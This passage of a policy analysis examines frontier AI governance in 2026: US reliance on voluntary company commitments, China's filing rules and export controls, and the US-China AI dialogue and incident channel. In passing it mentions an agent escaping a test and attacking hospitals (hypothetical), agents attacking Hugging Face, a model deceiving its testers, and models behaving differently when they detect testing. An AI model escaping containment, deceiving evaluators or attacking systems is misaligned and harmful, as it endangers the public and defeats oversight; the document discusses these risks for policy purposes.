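The administration can act against one of these companies within a day, yet it has left most safety measures up to them. Its officials defend this choice partly by arguing that the companies understand their models better than regulators do, and that a detailed rule might be out of date before it took effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the pace of the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on AI. Vice President JD Vance also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

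The Joint Commitment itself requires outside auditors, which weakens the argument from complexity. If auditors can assess a company's controls under a voluntary commitment, they could also do so under a legal duty. A law could require the audit and leave the technical details to standards that experts revise every few months.

The other main argument is competition with China. The administration wants the best American systems in use quickly, and fears that slow approvals would give Chinese developers time to catch up. A delay of a month or two would use up much of the American lead. Amodei accepted part of this reasoning after the White House meeting, when he said that the companies had to win the race and "win safely".

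The events of June complicate this case. RANE warned that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A published rule that applied to everyone would probably have damaged foreign customers' trust less than an unexplained withdrawal. The administration was willing to accept a delay when it saw an immediate danger to national security, but it has been much less willing to do so for dangers that develop more slowly or are harder to prove.

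Voluntary terms also suit the government because it, like the companies, can change or ignore them, and it doesn't need to ask Congress. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risk to the public. Congress may take up the question again in 2027, when Democrats will lead it, but Trump still opposes new federal legislation.

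### Dependence on American access

The June withdrawal showed other governments that their access to frontier models depends on decisions in Washington. They had already seen this with chips, but a country keeps the chips it has bought, whereas it can immediately lose access to a model that runs in an American company's data centre. A government that uses such a model in its tax office or cyber defences gives the United States some influence over them.

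A country can reduce this dependence by keeping a second supplier. Another American company offers only limited protection because it is subject to the same government. An open-weight model offers more because nobody can recall it. But many of the best open-weight models have weak safeguards, so a country may gain independence from Washington but lose some safety. American restrictions on access may therefore make it harder to build support for limits on open-weight releases.

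Some governments would rather be among the trusted partners. The United States announced Pax Silica in 2025 to bring together countries that are home to advanced technology companies, and presented new initiatives for the group in June 2026. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers many of the same subjects, from critical minerals to chip manufacturing. Its signatories say they want an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". A government that has signed such a text and hopes for early access to the next model will probably hesitate to impose a costly rule on the company that makes it.

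The US government has also objected directly to foreign rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology firms. If the European Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to consider both the legal merits and possible US retaliation against European carmakers and farmers.

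American law could also make compliance with European law impossible. If a letter like June's were in force when the European Commission demanded a model's weights, Anthropic would need an American licence to hand them over. Without the licence, it would have to choose between an EU fine and breaking American export law, which can be a crime. This conflict could not arise in June, because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, but a future letter could cause it.

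### When the home state opposes a norm

A norm can survive if the home state merely loses interest. The Biden administration supported the Seoul commitments in 2024 and left office three weeks before the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Several American companies still published theirs by then or soon after. The new administration had other priorities, but it did not punish companies for publishing, and publishing was only a small burden.

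A norm can survive open criticism from Washington. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, months after Vance's speech in Paris, because they wanted to sell in Europe and expected the law to apply to them whether or not they signed. Meta refused, and the government's hostility to foreign regulation may have made refusal look safer. A state with a large market can therefore sustain a norm against the home state's wishes, as long as the home state does not make compliance cost companies more than the market is worth to them.

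The Pentagon dispute is an example of the home state raising the cost of following a norm. Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost federal business as punishment, but it had other customers and strong convictions, and it could go to court. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in. Foreign governments could have done little to make up for its lost contracts, unless several had promised to buy from companies that kept the same limits.

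A norm is least likely to succeed when companies need their home state's permission to comply. If other governments wanted their own experts to test every frontier model before release, the US government could prevent it with a letter to each American developer. Britain's AI Security Institute could keep its access to their models only as long as the US government allowed it. The US government could also block agreements to share dangerous findings with foreign regulators or to store a copy of a model's weights abroad.

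The president does not control everything that happens to these companies in the United States, however. California requires its developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. A judge in California has also blocked the February measures, at least temporarily, and OpenAI faces a class action there under the state's computer-crime law over the attack on Hugging Face. Foreign governments that cannot persuade the White House could give state legislators evidence and draft standards, since state laws bind the companies where they are headquartered. Congress could still override those laws, and some members have already tried.

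## China as home state, and its talks with the United States

Beijing closely controls some of the decisions made by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but leaves others, including many about dangerous capabilities, to the companies. China requires an official check before many AI services reach the public, a requirement the United States has avoided. The Communist Party also has ways to influence companies that American officials lack. A Chinese developer has little hope of overturning a decision by Beijing in court, whereas Anthropic could sue when Washington punished it.

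### What a developer has to register

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion must first carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This filing, as officials call it, works much like a licence because the regulator can test the model and delay the launch. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services. The process is now routine, and Beijing announced two more filings in July 2026 and Shanghai another two in September.

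A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test for, ranging from inciting people to subvert the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

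These tests mainly assess what a model says rather than what it can do. A model that could plan an attack on a power company would probably pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, and do not clearly cover a company that uploads a model's weights to a foreign website.

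Beijing has recognised more severe dangers. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of human control and AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks without giving developers specific duties. China requires a check before release, which the United States does not, but the check would have to cover different risks to serve as a norm for frontier AI.

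### How far the companies decide for themselves

China's government wants its AI industry to grow quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI devices and agents through most of the economy by 2027, and local governments subsidise computing power. Companies can expect support as long as they help to meet these aims.

The four companies depend on the state to different degrees. Zhipu began at Tsinghua University and has taken money from several city governments. DeepSeek was funded by the profits of its founder's hedge fund, so it did not need state investors to get started. Alibaba is a listed company with a large cloud business, and it was a target of the regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2023. Alibaba bought a large stake in Moonshot, a start-up, in 2024, although the two companies' models compete.

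Even the most independent Chinese AI companies can attract political attention. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day his company released R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek after the release to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of NVIDIA's, but that technical problems forced the company to return to NVIDIA's chips for training. Evidently, the government could influence DeepSeek's choice of supplier, but it could not fix the technical problems, and it let the company switch back.

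The companies also make different choices about releases, which suggests that no single authority decides for all of them. In 2025 Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while releasing the weights of smaller ones, whereas DeepSeek released the weights of its best models. If the Chinese government promised another government that Chinese models would meet a safety standard, it would still have to impose that standard on companies with different owners, products and reasons to comply. It could probably do so faster than the US government, because it would not need to persuade a legislature or win a lawsuit.

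### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments made at Seoul, but the Chinese ones cover many of the same subjects.

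| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for keeping the commitments | Set up a safety team or similar body |
| Testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Test models before release, including by attacking them as an adversary would |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risks | Manage risks, with no thresholds for severe harm |
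| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data, software and hardware |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety practices and a model's abilities and limits, with no deadline |
| Research | Give priority to research on risks to society | Advance research on frontier safety |

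The Chinese text gives more attention to data and infrastructure, on which Chinese law already imposes duties. Its largest omission is the rule for stopping, so a company could keep every commitment in the text and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The commitments also have no deadline, which makes them hard for outsiders to check, since nobody can say on a given date that a company has failed.

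A later version, presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added promises to guard against frontier risks and to cooperate internationally. It covered more of the same subjects as the Seoul commitments, but still did not commit companies to stop at a stated level of danger. The alliance's connection to the industry ministry could matter more than the wording. A Chinese company that drops the pledge may annoy the officials who subsidise it, which could deter it more than the criticism an American company may face for dropping a voluntary pledge.

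### What Chinese developers have published

METR's December 2025 list of safety frameworks included no Chinese company, and Z.ai's framework was still missing in July 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote China's most detailed framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework has "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

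The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and American models against these lines in July 2025. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now well over a year old, but the tests showed that a Chinese institution can run such evaluations and publish the results, which makes it harder for companies to say that the methods do not exist.

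DeepSeek has published one of the fuller safety evaluations among Chinese companies. Its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, reported that the model gave many more unsafe answers when users tried to trick it. But the paper came out months after the model, and it did not say what would make DeepSeek withhold a model.

Outsiders can, however, check many Chinese models directly because the weights are public. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States could test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without asking the company's permission. The leading American developers publish longer policies, but they decide who can examine their models closely. Outsiders can measure what a Chinese open-weight model does, but they know little about how the company tested it, secured it or decided to release it.

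### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American letter to Anthropic in June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' access to models that stayed on the company's own computers.

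Technology already made public through an open-source release or a scientific paper is exempt, which is sensible because a licence cannot recall it. The exemption protects everyone who already uses models such as DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3. It may not protect the first release of a new model, because the weights are not public until the company uploads them. The draft would give open-source exports a simplified licence, so Beijing apparently wants such releases to continue, but only after officials have had a chance to review them.

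This would give the government a check that the filing rules do not clearly provide. It could block a model with dangerous hacking capabilities, and the ministry has said that preventing misuse is one of its aims. It could also withhold a model because it was too good to share with American competitors. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and companies such as Moonshot would lose foreign users if the process became slow.

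Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft appeared, so registration has not stopped the most capable open releases so far. But an official in Beijing could now apply a norm against releasing certain weights, which was not true when DeepSeek uploaded R1.

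### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint measures. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) draws the lesson that delegations should pair senior officials with real technical experts. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

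Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. China's commerce ministry, quoted in CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade negotiators meet often, which could help sustain the dialogue, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt it.

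At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by or in November. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

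The American fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks, and mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, criticised China for not publishing a clear agenda of its own and so leaving the United States to shape much of the discussion.

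On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

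Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" among the fields for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than one specifically for AI.

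The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the Chinese account does not mention it, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would bind armed forces but hardly cover what a private developer may train or release.

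The leaders discussed AI in the promised month, but this was a weaker exchange than the one they had announced. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a swap of testing methods or a working incident channel. At a Brookings Institution event in October, the two experts who spoke most hopefully about the November talks wanted a regular, structured dialogue and a way to discuss fast-moving incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The public evidence suggests that the talks produced neither. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

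### What has to happen before an alert

The channel connects two governments, but companies will usually be the first to know about an incident. Suppose an American developer's agent escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese hospitals. The developer would have to notice, understand what it had seen and tell an American official. That official would have to judge the incident serious enough to report to a rival, and a Chinese official would have to warn the hospitals in time. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) identify the absence of companies as a key gap in the plan.

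If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have had no warning to send Beijing for about two months, even with a perfect hotline, because the company took that long to understand what its engineers had noticed.

American reporting duties are patchy. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The White House task force told developers in October to report incidents to the federal government, but nobody has announced a penalty for failing to do so. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set a shorter deadline, giving most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. But those rules mainly cover harm to networks and data,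 so a laboratory whose model deceived its testers without doing any damage might not have to report it.

Open-weight releases weaken the channel further, because Z.ai cannot see how people use downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Since many of the best Chinese models are open, even honest officials in Beijing may know less about their misuse than officials in Washington know about the misuse of American models.

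Officials also have to be willing to call and to answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An AI alert could easily sound like an accusation. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

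Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the channel can work without much trust because it only requires both sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities. He suggests named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. Talking about the Hugging Face attack would give officials low-risk practice, close to the habit of talking that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe in *Before the first AI crisis*. But neither government can rely on hearing about the next incident unless its companies have to report it.

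### Whether two governments could settle the matter

The United States and China together have legal power over almost every frontier developer. If both required the same test for hacking ability before release, the rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai without a UN vote. It would also largely remove companies' excuse that their foreign rivals are not bound. The Carnegie Endowment makes a related argument for official talks, that a model built in either country can cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

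Rivalry is the obvious obstacle. After agreeing to the alert channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A new American limit on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said such curbs threatened the détente. Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop its companies from catching up. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models scored only about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15 percent early in the year. With a gap this small, a government that honoured a pause while the other cheated could lose its position within months.

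James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, told the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI yet, citing the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of data. MacCarthy and Schonander would also limit the talks to technical exchanges on shared dangers, leaving out export controls and open-source policy. This narrower scope makes agreement easier. But open releases are the main way a Chinese company can undo a restriction that American companies accept, so an agreement that leaves them out could address only part of the problem.

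Promises about released models are easier to check than promises about training. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it refuses to help with an attack. Chinese officials have less access to American models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China and keep their weights secret. A promise about released models is therefore feasible if the Americans provide access for testing. Neither government can reliably tell what the other's companies are training, so a promise to limit training would need inspections, which neither has offered.

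For now the sceptics have the stronger argument about restraint. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects something "short of cooperation", such as exchanges on how to contain a model during tests or identify one that behaves differently when it detects a test. Each country would benefit from better methods even if the other ignored them, so neither has to trust the other first. An agreement would be more credible if both countries also adopted its terms domestically. China could add a hacking test to its filing standard without a new law, and the United States could publish the one it already uses. Companies in both countries would then know what the two governments expected of them, which the statements from Washington and Shenzhen have not made clear.
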